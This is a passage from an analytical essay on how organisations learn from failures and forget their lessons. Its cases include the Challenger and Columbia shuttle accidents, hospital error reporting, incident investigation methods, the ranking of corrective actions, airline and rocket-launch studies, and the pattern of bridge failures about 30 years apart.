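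This is evidence that organisations can learn without a disaster, and it comes from airlines rather than volunteers making decisions about an imaginary rover. It also fits the hurricane experiments, in which people learned nothing from events that looked harmless. O-ring erosion looked harmless to most of NASA for years. However, accidents are rare, and an airline that has just had a scare may have fewer problems afterwards anyway, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

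NASA also acted on obvious danger. It stopped flying to repair cracked metal liners in the shuttles' fuel lines because a failure there would clearly destroy the vehicle. After a flight in December 1988, on which debris left 707 marks and tore off a tile, engineers replaced the booster material that had come loose. The commander, Robert Gibson, told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that the shuttle might have burned through if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to lie under the missing tile. The investigating team also recommended design changes to eliminate debris in general, but foam continued to fall.

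### Why more reported errors can be good news

People have to hear about a warning before they can misjudge it. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units. Units where nurses thought well of their manager and team had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected fewer errors there.

She reasoned that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. According to Harvard Magazine, managers in some units treated mistakes as misbehaviour, and a nurse who had made one said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In other units, managers discussed their own mistakes, and nurses said they could trust their colleagues not to make them feel worse. Detected errors rose almost linearly with a unit's openness.

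Counts of reported errors can mislead. In an invented example, one hospital unit makes 40 errors a month and reports a fifth of them, so its manager sees 8. Another makes 20 and reports four-fifths, so its manager sees 16. The second unit appears to make twice as many errors as the first, although it actually makes half as many. A hospital that rewarded low counts would reward units for not reporting errors, and a manager who had just persuaded people to speak up would see the figures get worse.

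Eight units are too few to prove much, and Edmondson could not observe the true error rates, so some of the open units may have made more mistakes. Her warning about counts still holds, and it also applies to machines. Five of the seven known losses of ramp foam happened on Columbia's flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed this largely to camera coverage. NASA had usable pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but from only 14 of Discovery's 30. Two of the seven losses went unnoticed until the Board asked NASA to review its pictures.

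Permission to speak up isn't enough by itself, and people who do speak up may not be heard. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board found that this did not reflect reality. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July 1985 that a joint failure could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order", but his company was still working on a new seal when Challenger flew. The Presidential Commission was surprised to find that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

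### The hindsight objection

All these warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made this point about Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. A player knows that he may die, whereas NASA's managers considered one incident at a time and saw problems that seemed minor, among many others on an experimental vehicle.

Bench tests gave better evidence than the shuttle's flight record about how cold affected the O-rings. In the Presidential Commission's list of flights, all four with joints below 65 degrees had O-ring trouble, against 10 of the 19 warmer flights with recovered boosters. But all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of its leak test on the joints between the cases, and the higher pressure was itself a likely cause of damage. Among warm flights after that change, 8 of 11 had trouble. The remaining difference between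 cold and warm flights is a weak signal, and an honest engineer could have missed it. The same caution applies to the signals that OpenAI missed in 2026, and to the claim that AI developers are normalising deviance.

An organisation can decide in advance which anomalies stop work, while nobody has a launch date to protect. It then doesn't need to interpret each signal correctly as it arrives. For example, NASA could have ruled that flights stop if hot gas reaches the backup O-ring in a booster joint. That rule would have grounded the shuttle in early 1985, a year before the Challenger disaster. NASA could have chosen it without hindsight, because before the first shuttle flew it had already listed the joint among the parts whose total failure could kill the crew.

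NASA did have rules of this kind, but managers bypassed them. Mulloy had the authority to both impose and waive the launch constraint. Managers first closed foam anomalies without finding the cause, then launched in 1992 with one still open, and in 2002 declined to open one. A stopping rule therefore needs a threshold based on the design, because one based on past flights will shift as flight experience accumulates. It also needs someone other than the project's manager to approve exceptions.

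A rule that stopped flights after any O-ring erosion would have grounded the shuttle after its second mission until Thiokol had a better joint. NASA's managers could have said, correctly, that they were giving up flights to prevent an accident that might never happen. With enough rules like that, the shuttle would hardly have flown, and people who work under such rules learn to sign waivers. It seems better to have a few stopping rules, for parts whose failure would kill the crew, and to make exceptions very hard to get.

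## From investigation to changed practice

Stopping work gives an organisation time to investigate, but to improve safety it still has to choose corrective actions, pay for them, carry them out and check that they worked. Researchers know less about these later steps because, as *Designing System Reforms* points out, most have studied how people investigate incidents and analyse the data.

### Where the lessons get lost

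Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, divided the learning process into 11 steps in four stages. An organisation first investigates: people report and register the incident, and investigators decide how deeply to look, collect the facts and analyse them. It then plans by making recommendations, ranking them and writing an action plan. Next it intervenes by telling people about the plan and finding the resources to carry it out. Finally, it evaluates the result.

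They surveyed Dutch safety professionals and analysed 303 complete replies from seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. Of these respondents, 65 per cent thought their organisation investigated well, 60 per cent that it planned well, 51 per cent that it intervened well and 38 per cent that it evaluated well. Because each stage depends on the one before, they multiplied the four figures:

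0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08

They multiplied the shares for the four stages and concluded that organisations use less than 10 per cent of what they could learn. But these are shares of respondents, not of lessons, and multiplying them assumes that organisations that do one stage well are no more likely than others to do the next well. That seems wrong, because a single factor explained 70 per cent of the variation in how respondents rated the steps. If the organisations that evaluate well also do the other three stages well, 38 per cent of all organisations do all four well. The decline from stage to stage is therefore more credible than the 10 per cent estimate.

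When asked for their organisation's main bottleneck, 20 per cent of respondents named evaluation and 19 per cent named reporting. Nearly all (98 per cent) had a formal arrangement for reporting incidents, but only 53 per cent had one for evaluating the response. Organisations that did evaluate often checked only that somebody had carried out the action. The chemical industry did better than other sectors at most steps, but not at evaluation.

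The respondents may have been generous about investigation, since safety professionals often do that work themselves. However, case studies of three companies found similar problems. Planned actions got lost among those from audits and earlier incidents. Managers rarely ranked them because every action seemed necessary, so which ones went ahead depended on the available time and money. The companies usually chose quick fixes and often neglected the more complex underlying causes. They also tended to fix a problem only where it had occurred. SpaceX would have made that mistake if it had replaced the struts and ignored the wire ropes. Drupsteen's later study with Peter Hasle, *Why do organizations not learn from incidents*, adds that some organisations lacked expertise or had nobody who felt responsible for the work.

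Investigating more incidents can make it harder to change practice. Cooke warns that a system for learning from incidents will collapse if it has to handle too many. Staff interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* called investigation an "industry" and thought it left less time for acting on the results. *Closing investigations*, a study of English health policy, found that rigid deadlines can encourage people to finish an investigation rather than learn from it. Under the Energy Institute's guidance, *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), operators should decide clearly which incidents and near misses warrant investigation. People can still report everything, as long as someone sorts the reports.

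### How the method shapes the remedy

The invented power station from earlier has replaced its three-minute generator test with a run of many hours. Before each run, a technician turns a switch from "automatic" to "manual". He has to turn it back afterwards, or the engine will not respond to a start signal. One evening the run ends just as the shift changes, and he goes home without turning the switch back. A colleague notices nine hours later. The grid did not fail during those nine hours, so this is a near miss.

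Investigators could use *root-cause analysis*, which PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019) traces to industrial accidents and which hospitals now use widely. In a common version, they keep asking why. The engine would not have started because the switch was in manual. The technician had forgotten the switch because he was busy handing over to the next shift and the instruction was on the last page of the procedure. The investigators stop there and call that the root cause.

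The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. An accident happens when the holes line up. Investigators who use this model list the defences that should have caught a mistake and ask why each one failed. Suppose a technician leaves an engine switched to manual. Investigators might find that a second technician, who was supposed to check the switch, signed the form from the office. They might also find that the control room lamp that should have shown the engine was in manual had burnt out, and that the incoming shift's checklist did not mention the switch.

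Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, *STAMP* (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a process don't keep it within safe limits. Her investigation method, *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), starts from the hazard, which here is a plant without backup power. Investigators map everyone who helps control it, from the technician to the regulator, and ask what each was responsible for, what each believed and why their decisions made sense to them. The shift supervisor thought the generator was ready because his screen showed the test as complete once the engine stopped. The planners had lengthened the test without noticing that it would overlap with shift changes.

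| Method | Corrective actions it might yield |
|---|---|
| Root-cause analysis | Retrain the technician; print the instruction in bold; remind crews at shift changes |
| Layered defences | Make the second technician sign at the switch; repair the lamp and add an alarm; put the switch on the incoming shift's checklist |
| CAST | Show the switch's position on the supervisor's screen; end tests well before the shift changes; make planners go through a new test with the crews who will run it |

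Real investigations overlap more than this. According to PSNet, root-cause analysis is meant to uncover underlying problems rather than dwell on individual mistakes, so a good analyst who kept asking why could have reached the planners. But the analyst has to choose where to stop. An article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing argues that people are drawn to the idea of a single root cause because it gives them an illusion of control. It also argues that management causes, such as pressure to raise output, may be the most important to fix and are the most likely to be missing from accident reports.

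*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists CAST among four methods that have come into wide use since about 2000 for studying accidents as failures of whole systems. *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events* (Samost, Dekker and colleagues) presents this kind of analysis as a more powerful alternative for hospitals, although Leveson co-wrote it and is not a neutral judge. A method that finds more causes also tends to produce more corrective actions, which doesn't help a company that already loses track of the actions it has.

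The choice of method matters because investigators tend to find what they look for. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* examined eight accident investigation manuals. All of them used complex but linear models, in which one thing leads to another, and the causes investigators found reflected the model's assumptions. Those causes then typically became the specific problems to fix. An article from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, adds that people rarely state these models openly. Sweden's nuclear regulator seems to have recognised this problem. Because the country's nuclear industry had used one investigation method since the 1990s, the regulator had Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) survey the alternatives in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*.

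The remedies available also influence which causes investigators identify. *What you find is not always what you fix* draws on interviews with 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which somebody could see a practical remedy. The reasons were mostly similar to the organisational problems behind accidents, rather than mistakes in the investigators' thinking. An investigation team might never record that a power station's planners work in isolation, because it can't reorganise the planning department. It would be better to record such causes anyway and mark them as unresolved, so that someone with more authority can see when they recur.

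### Strong and weak corrective actions

Safety engineers commonly rank corrective actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. For the generator, the ranking might look like this, with the strongest first:

1. Remove the hazard by design. A separate test circuit could leave the engine in automatic throughout, so that nobody has to touch the switch.
2. Make the mistake physically difficult. The technician might need a key to start the test, and be unable to take it out and hand it in until the switch is back in automatic.
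3. Detect the mistake automatically, for example with an alarm that sounds if the switch is in manual when no test is running.
4. Rely on procedures, such as checklists and a second person's signature.
5. Rely on memory and care, through retraining, warning labels and reminders.

Retraining helps only the people who attend, and only while they remember it. The test circuit also protects the plant from a newcomer who has never heard of the incident. However, a redesign can create a new hazard, as the locked cockpit doors did. The manual setting stops the engine from starting while a mechanic has his hands in it, so removing the switch would endanger him. A weaker action may also be right for the months before the new circuit arrives.

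I would be reluctant to drop the action of going through new tests with the crews just because a stronger one exists. It ranks low for strength because it is only a procedure, but it could catch problems in every test the planners write from now on, whereas the test circuit deals with one switch.

The stronger actions usually take more time and money, which is probably why organisations often choose weaker ones. According to OSHwiki, a European reference site on workplace safety, people have little time to compare solutions right after an incident and sometimes choose poor ones. The quick fixes at Drupsteen's three companies fit this pattern. PSQH's *Report from NPSF Revitalizes Root Cause Analysis* reports that nearly all American health systems use root-cause analysis but many are dissatisfied with the results. In response, a patient safety foundation renamed the method "Root Cause Analysis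 and Action". These sources suggest that organisations prefer quick fixes, but they don't show what share of corrective actions is weak.

### Blameless review and accountability

In a *blameless review*, people can describe what they did without fear of punishment, and reviewers assume that each person acted reasonably given what they knew. In a *just culture*, a related idea, managers don't punish honest mistakes, but they coach people who take risky shortcuts and discipline those who knowingly put others in serious danger.

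The main argument for both is practical. If the power station punishes the technician, the next person who finds the switch in manual may turn it back and say nothing, and the planners won't learn that their test overlaps with the shift change. Edmondson similarly found that fewer errors were detected in hospital units where nurses feared their managers. Cooke describes a study by Hofmann and Stetzer, who found that workers in a poor safety climate were less willing to attribute an accident to a colleague's actions, possibly to protect each other. Neither study shows that blameless review reduces accidents, but both suggest that investigators learn less when people are afraid.

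One objection to blameless review is that it can also protect managers. A finding such as "the test overlapped with the shift change" blames nobody, but it leaves out that a manager approved the schedule after the crews had complained. Cooke notes that critics could see talk of "unavoidable accidents" as a way for people to avoid responsibility for prevention. A just culture has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as reckless. If that person is the plant manager, he may judge a technician's missed step more harshly than his own decision to cut staff.

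Incident reports should include the decisions people made, but organisations can still spare those people punishment. Reviewers can record who decided what, and on what information, all the way up to the plant manager. A named senior manager can then be accountable for getting the corrective actions done. Someone outside the chain of command should judge the rare cases of recklessness. AI developers need the same independence when they investigate their own incidents.

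Senior managers may also not recognise a failure as one, even when no defensive routine keeps the subject out of meetings. Interviews at companies that operate hazardous technologies found that engineers valued failures and wanted to learn everything they could from them, whereas senior managers thought in terms of continuous improvement, in which the company never fails but only performs a little below perfection.

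The generator shows how both attitudes can fit the same facts. Nine hours out of service in a year is an availability of 99.9 per cent, which a senior manager could reasonably call excellent. An engineer would be more worried that the plant had no backup power for nine hours and nobody knew. The figure is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a planned repair, which the crew can prepare for, from a fault nobody has noticed. Senior managers control the budget, so their view is likely to decide whether the plant gets a test circuit or a reminder.

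### What software teams did with their lessons

Google and some other organisations have published their methods for learning from software failures, but they rarely report whether the methods lead to lasting change. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2026) examines a national space research centre where the researchers expected to find good practice. They interviewed ten engineers in its flight software department, which supports about 15 space missions, and compared the answers with those from five earlier interviews in defence, health care, manufacturing and the car industry.

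None of the ten described a formal process for learning from failures. Eight said that writing lessons down was informal and up to the individual, and all had faced the same types of problem more than once. When they got stuck, they asked the department's most experienced engineer. He recalled a project manager who rang him, apparently in tears, because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the failure, and a fix had already existed for three months. He also described questionnaires for reviewing failures and for applying the lessons to new designs, but nobody else mentioned them, and he admitted that people didn't use them.

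The engineers all said they lacked time. Six of the ten mentioned turnover, and one said people joined and left every six months. Many thought following good general practice was enough, although one of their guidelines ran to 150 to 200 pages and even the engineer who described it couldn't list all the rules. An interviewee in the car industry said several root-cause analyses had found the same cause, but nobody had made the fix a priority. But one recurring problem at the space centre stopped after the team wrote a short guideline and newcomers followed it, so a weak corrective action can work if people know about it.

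Fifteen interviews can't show how often failures recur. Two of the ten engineers were also co-authors of the study, though they took no part in the coding or analysis. Written records can better show what happens after a review. Pope and Sillito (2026) used ten years of public records from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. They started with 477 incident reports containing 1,362 corrective actions, and compared 810 tasks that came from those reports with 492 other software tasks.

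Engineers completed 72.6 per cent of the post-incident tasks and 61.6 per cent of other tasks. The difference was mainly because more of the other tasks turned out to be duplicates or invalid. The post-incident rate is much better than the interviews at the space centre would suggest. However, 411 of the corrective actions had no link to a task or a code change, so the records don't show whether anyone carried them out. If nobody did, and engineers completed the rest at the same rate as the tracked tasks, the overall completion rate would be only about half.

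The work was also slow. The median post-incident task took 68 days, compared with 29 days for other tasks, and a quarter of post-incident tasks took 447 days or more. Engineers gave these tasks higher priority, but priority had no measurable relation to how long a task stayed open, except for the few emergencies, which took a median of 12 hours. Some tasks waited because engineers had forgotten them or had other work. Others took a long time because engineers were still trying to understand the incident.

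More than half (53.6 per cent) of the post-incident code changes were to the configuration of Wikimedia's servers, compared with 11.6 per cent of other changes. These configuration changes were typically six lines long and most often affected monitoring, alerts, logs or a database. Many would probably fall in the middle of the ranking, since an alert helps people notice a problem but doesn't remove it. But Pope and Sillito sorted the changes by location rather than strength, and a six-line change to a setting can remove a hazard completely.

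The researchers followed each change only until it entered the code repository, so they can't say whether it prevented anything. Waiting to see whether an incident happens again is a poor test for rare failures anyway, as the shuttle's 24 safe flights showed. If crews at the power station leave the switch in manual once every five years on average, they have about an 82 per cent chance of not doing so in the next year, even if the corrective actions achieved nothing.

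The plant could learn more from a drill. With a second generator ready, a supervisor could leave the switch in manual and time how long it takes someone to notice. If it takes nine hours again, the new checks aren't working.

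## How much organisations learn from failure, and how fast they forget

To find out whether organisations generally become safer after they fail, researchers have compared the records of many organisations over many years. Those who studied rockets, airlines and railways have mostly concluded that organisations learn from failure. The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because a common statistical method shows apparent learning even in random numbers.

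### A learning curve that allows for forgetting

In general form, the *learning curve* that the wartime aircraft factories followed is

y = a·x^(−b)

Here y can be a cost or an error rate, x is the experience gathered so far, and a and b are constants. The curve assumes that organisations never forget, so ten airframes built a decade ago count for as much as ten built last month.

To allow for forgetting, researchers replace x with a stock of knowledge, K, that loses a fixed share of itself every month:

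K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

In this formula, q(t) is what the organisation learns in month t, and λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. After a year, 54 per cent of a lesson is left if λ is 0.95 (0.95^12), and 89 per cent if λ is 0.99.

The difference matters more over the long gaps between serious failures. After five years, 5 per cent of the lesson is left if λ is 0.95, and 55 per cent if λ is 0.99. Columbia broke up 17 years after Challenger, and over that time even a λ of 0.99 would leave only 13 per cent.

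A busy factory keeps replacing the knowledge it loses. If it stops for a year, with λ at 0.95 and b at 0.32, its costs will be about 22 per cent higher when it restarts. An organisation that learns only from disasters is like the idle factory, because it goes for long periods with nothing new to learn from. The formula is crude because it applies the same λ to every lesson, whether the lesson is built into a test circuit or remembered by only one engineer.

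### Rockets, airlines and railways

Rocket launches suit this kind of research because they fail often enough to study statistically and the failures are hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 launches, 426 of them failures, by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations with earlier failures on record were less likely to fail than organisations with none. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year organisations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. These figures correspond to a λ of about 0.99 for failures and 0.91 for successes.

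The 34 per cent is hard to interpret because it describes how learning from success fades. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the two researchers found little significant learning of this kind. They added that organisations in other settings might learn from success.

Airlines have far more incidents than rocket makers have launch failures, so researchers can also compare kinds of incident. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether airlines learn more when their past accidents and incidents had varied causes. They used official reports on 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They then measured variety with an index:

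variety = −Σ P_i ln(P_i)

P_i is the share of causes in category i. An accident with three pilot errors scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

The airlines averaged 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An airline's later rate was 0.88 lower when the causes within each of its recent events were more varied by one standard deviation (a typical difference between airlines). It was 1.66 lower when the causes were that much more varied across all its recent events taken together. Both effects are large, at about 22 and 41 per cent of the average.

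An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how varied failures might help an airline learn. Within a year, one of his airline's pilots took off without de-icing the aircraft, and its mechanics forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The events looked unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying to get a flight away on time. If both events had been de-icing mistakes, the airline might only have retrained its pilots. Consistent with this example, airlines whose failures had more varied causes later had fewer pilot errors. Repeated experience of one type of cause did not generally make that type less common, except in accidents with a single cause.

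Still, an airline with more events usually has more kinds of cause. In these data, the number of past events and the variety of their causes had a correlation of 0.82, and the number of events no longer had a significant effect once the researchers included variety. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from variety and how much from having more events to study.

The variety effect appeared among specialist airlines, which fly one or a few types of aircraft, but not among the largest carriers. The largest carriers improved as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because they have departments that study other airlines' accidents. But industry experience grows every year, so the improvement could also reflect better technology or stricter rules.

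Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, found that whether an organisation learns more from its own experience or from that of others can also depend on its recent performance. They studied the accident costs of large US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. A railway benefited more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aspired to. When the rate moved away from that level, it benefited less from its own accidents and more from those of other railways. They argue that managers near their target refine what they already do, while managers off target search more widely. If so, a railway meeting its safety target may be missing useful lessons from its competitors.

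In Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours?*|

A later chapter on the same industry describes four routes by which a railway can learn from accidents. The railway can analyse its own accidents, copy what other railways did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow rules that regulators base on patterns across the whole system. Aircraft makers learned much of what they know about fatigue by the last two routes.

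The evidence on whether more severe failures prompt more learning is mixed. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis interpret research on airlines, mines and rocket launches as showing that they do. But Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more severe recent events later had higher rates of accidents and incidents, except for specialist airlines, which had lower rates. Severe accidents may not have made the other airlines less safe, because a badly run airline may have both more accidents and more severe ones.

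### Surgeons and quiz-takers

Studies of individuals suggest the opposite. Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino (2013) followed 71 heart surgeons through about 6,500 operations using a new technique. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes.

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach (2019) found something similar in five experiments with 1,674 participants. People answered questions with only two possible answers, so being told "wrong" revealed the right answer just as clearly as being told "right". On a later test, those told they were wrong remembered less than those told they were right. When people watched somebody else answer, they learned as much from that person's failures as from the successes. The researchers concluded that people stop paying attention when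 they fail because failure threatens their self-esteem.

These findings are compatible with organisations learning from failure. When a rocket explodes, most of the people who study the wreckage did not design the part that broke, so they are studying somebody else's failure. A surgeon whose patient dies may have to draw the lesson alone. This suggests that an organisation will learn more if it assigns an investigation to people whose reputations don't depend on the result, though none of these studies tested that directly.

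The explanation also assumes that those people hear about the failure. Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame, and they usually said 2 to 5 per cent. When she asked what share people treated as blameworthy, they said 70 to 90 per cent. Engineers who fear blame can't hide a launch failure, but a nurse can keep quiet about a wrong dose.

### Finding learning in random numbers

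Another possible explanation is that some of the learning never happened. In many of these studies, researchers count each organisation's past successes and failures and estimate how both totals affect its chance of failing next time. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this method.

Suppose a hospital fails in 1 per cent of its operations, at random, and never gets better or worse. Its operations are then divided, in order, into groups that each end with the next failure. Within each group, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises. A calculation based on these counts therefore shows failure becoming more likely as successes accumulate. To balance this, it also shows failure becoming less likely as failures accumulate, which looks like learning.

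The usual significance tests don't reveal the mistake because they don't account for how running totals drift. In 1,000 sets of random data, most results looked statistically significant.

The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among those with similar models, and their main finding goes in the same direction as the error. The finding could still be right, because they used additional controls that may have reduced the problem, and nobody reran their launch data for the paper. But the error also makes their 89 per cent figure doubtful, because they estimated forgetting with the same kind of model. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study is also on the list, but it is probably less affected, because they counted only the last three years of events and their main measure was variety. The error can't easily explain the surgeons' results, which go in the opposite direction.

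*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* then applies both the usual method and a better one to American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. With the usual method, hospitals seemed to learn from patients who died within a day of surgery, but the same method found an effect twice as large in random data. The better method, applied to all 111,719 transplants, tests only whether a death affects the next few operations. After such a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of about 1.1 per cent. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

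This is good evidence against quick learning but little evidence either way about slow learning. The test covered the previous ten transplants, and hospitals did one about every nine days on average, so it went back roughly three months. As Wikimedia's records showed, changes ordered after a failure can take much longer. In this test, a hospital that took a year to change its procedures would look as if it had learned nothing.

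### Improvement without learning

Even with a better method, a failure rate can fall for reasons unrelated to learning. One reason is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If 1,000 equally safe airlines each average one incident a year, about 80 of them will have three or more this year through bad luck, with an average of 3.3. Next year those 80 will average one, a fall of 70 per cent, and any safety campaign they started in between will seem to have worked.

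For one of their tests, Haunschild and Sullivan argued that regression to the mean would have reduced every repeated type of cause, whereas they saw a reduction only for single-cause accidents. That argument is reasonable for that test, but it doesn't cover their main result. Small airlines are especially prone to regression to the mean. An airline that has one incident in 2,000 departures in a year has a rate of 50 per 100,000 departures, and will quite possibly have a rate of zero the next year.

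Survivorship can produce the same illusion. Suppose 50 careful rocket companies each have a 10 per cent chance of failure and 50 careless ones each have a 50 per cent chance. On their first launches, 30 of the 100 fail. If those 30 go out of business, the expected failure rate on the next launches falls from 30 to 24 per cent, although no company has changed anything.

Changes in reporting can also distort these figures, as in Edmondson's hospital units. If people report less once a scare has faded, an airline's record improves even though its flights are no safer. Haunschild and Sullivan caution that pilot errors may appear to have fallen in their own data because investigators became less inclined to blame pilots.

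The airline study also had to rely mostly on minor events, because fatal accidents happened about once in three million flights. One of its "accidents" was an injury to a flight attendant who was not seated during severe turbulence. An airline could prevent many injuries like that without making a crash less likely. The direction of the results is plausible, particularly as Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's later study also found improvement after accidents, but a safety manager shouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

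### How fast knowledge fades

Forgetting is easier to measure in factories, which record new figures every month. During the Second World War, American shipyards built thousands of Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) estimated that the yards lost about a quarter of their production knowledge each month. Peter Thompson (2007) used better data from the same programme and estimated a monthly loss closer to 5 per cent.

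Lanier Benkard (2000) studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a three-engined airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, as the learning curve predicts, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4 per cent of its experience a month. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the aircraft, some of the experience workers still had did not apply to it.

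| Knowledge | Kept each month | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 75% | 3% | Almost none |
| Liberty ships, 2007 estimate | About 95% | About 54% | About 5% |
| L-1011 aircraft | About 96% | About 61% | About 9% |
| Launch successes | 91% | 34% | Under 1% |
| Launch failures | 99% | 89% | About 56% |

The two Liberty ship estimates show how much the estimated rate of forgetting depends on the data. The differences between the other estimates could be real, since people probably remember a rocket explosion for longer than an ordinary week on an assembly line, but they could also come from the studies' methods.

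Staff turnover and gaps in production often go together. When orders fall, a manufacturer lays people off, and some have found other jobs by the time it wants them back. Those who stay get out of practice. Either way, the manufacturer loses *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people have but can't fully write down, such as recognising from the sound of a drill that the hole is going wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* points out that companies then recreate or buy knowledge they once had, using time and money they could have spent on something else.

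The loss of safety knowledge is also harder to notice than the loss of production skill. A factory manager can see within weeks that each aircraft is taking longer to build, and can start retraining people. If the same factory forgets why it tests a bolt, nothing looks different until a bolt breaks. Polidoro's *Never Again… Until Next Time* calls complacency the most common cause of forgetting, ahead of turnover, reorganisation and new leaders, but gives no figures to support that order.

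### Attention that swings back

An organisation can also remember a lesson but stop acting on it because its attention has shifted elsewhere. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed this idea in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). In their model, a serious error shifts a company's focus towards safety and away from goals such as innovation and efficiency. As this effect weakens, the company turns back to those other goals and becomes more likely to make another serious error.

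The researchers developed the theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies, which is better than testing it on the same accidents. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. A serious error was a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, a refusal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug, or a new boxed warning on a label. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials. These changes faded with time.

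The pattern fits the model, but other explanations are possible. The FDA may require more trials after a safety problem, and a company that withdraws a drug loses income that could have paid for new research. Testing may later decline because the company has answered the safety question. Eight years is also too short a period to show many companies going through the whole cycle twice. The study gives reasonable evidence that companies change direction after a serious error and then drift back, and weaker evidence that the drift causes the next error.

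In 2024, Liu and Triantis built a computer simulation of the idea. In their model, an error immediately raises the company's attention to safety, which then fades. Knowledge changes more slowly, growing while attention is high and shrinking when attention is too low to sustain it. More knowledge makes errors less likely, but with fewer errors to renew it, attention falls, knowledge shrinks and errors become more likely again.

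In one run of the model, a single error occurs in month 20. Attention peaks immediately, but knowledge keeps growing after attention begins to fall. A manager who cut the safety budget as soon as attention fell would be cutting it while people were still learning. In another run, the company's attention depends on its current chance of an error, which starts at 3.5 per cent. The company swings between learning and forgetting, but each swing is smaller than the last, and it settles with slightly more knowledge than it had at the start. In this model, the cycle continues only if new shocks keep occurring.

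In the simulation, a company that puts safety first has fewer errors than one that puts profit first, but it also ends up with less safety knowledge. This is because companies in the model learn only in response to errors or the risk of them, and not from tests or other companies' accidents. Liu and Triantis acknowledge that they have not validated the model with real data. Since they built forgetting into it, it can show what would follow if companies forget in this way, but not whether they do.

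### Does a major bridge fail every 30 years?

In 1977, Paul Sibly and Alistair Walker pointed out that bridge engineering had its own version of the failure cycle, with major failures about 30 years apart. The American engineer Henry Petroski later popularised the idea.

| Bridge | Year of failure | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 |
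| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 |
| Milford Haven, Wales | 1970 | 30 |

Their explanation is plausible. Engineers design the first bridges of a new type cautiously. When those bridges stand, engineers make later ones longer or lighter, until an effect once small enough to ignore, such as that of wind on a slender deck, brings one down. Starbuck and Milliken similarly describe managers who trim safety margins after each success. Petroski added that 30 years is about one professional generation, so the engineers who understood the original limits may have retired by then.

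The pattern implied another failure in about 2000. In June 2000, London's Millennium Bridge swayed so much under pedestrians that its operators closed it two days after it opened. Petroski counted this as the next failure in the pattern, although the bridge did not collapse.

Sibly and Walker picked the five bridges from a much longer list of failures that had already happened, so the regular gaps may partly reflect their choice. If the three middle failures had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance of every gap being at least 28 years would be only about 1 in 1,400, but that calculation assumes that they chose the bridges without knowing the dates. They left out the railway bridge at Münchenstein in Switzerland, whose collapse in 1891 killed more than 70 people and led engineers to reconsider how they calculated buckling, and Canada's Duplessis Bridge, whose steel cracked in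 the cold in 1951. With those two included, the gaps become 32, 12, 16, 33, 11 and 19 years.

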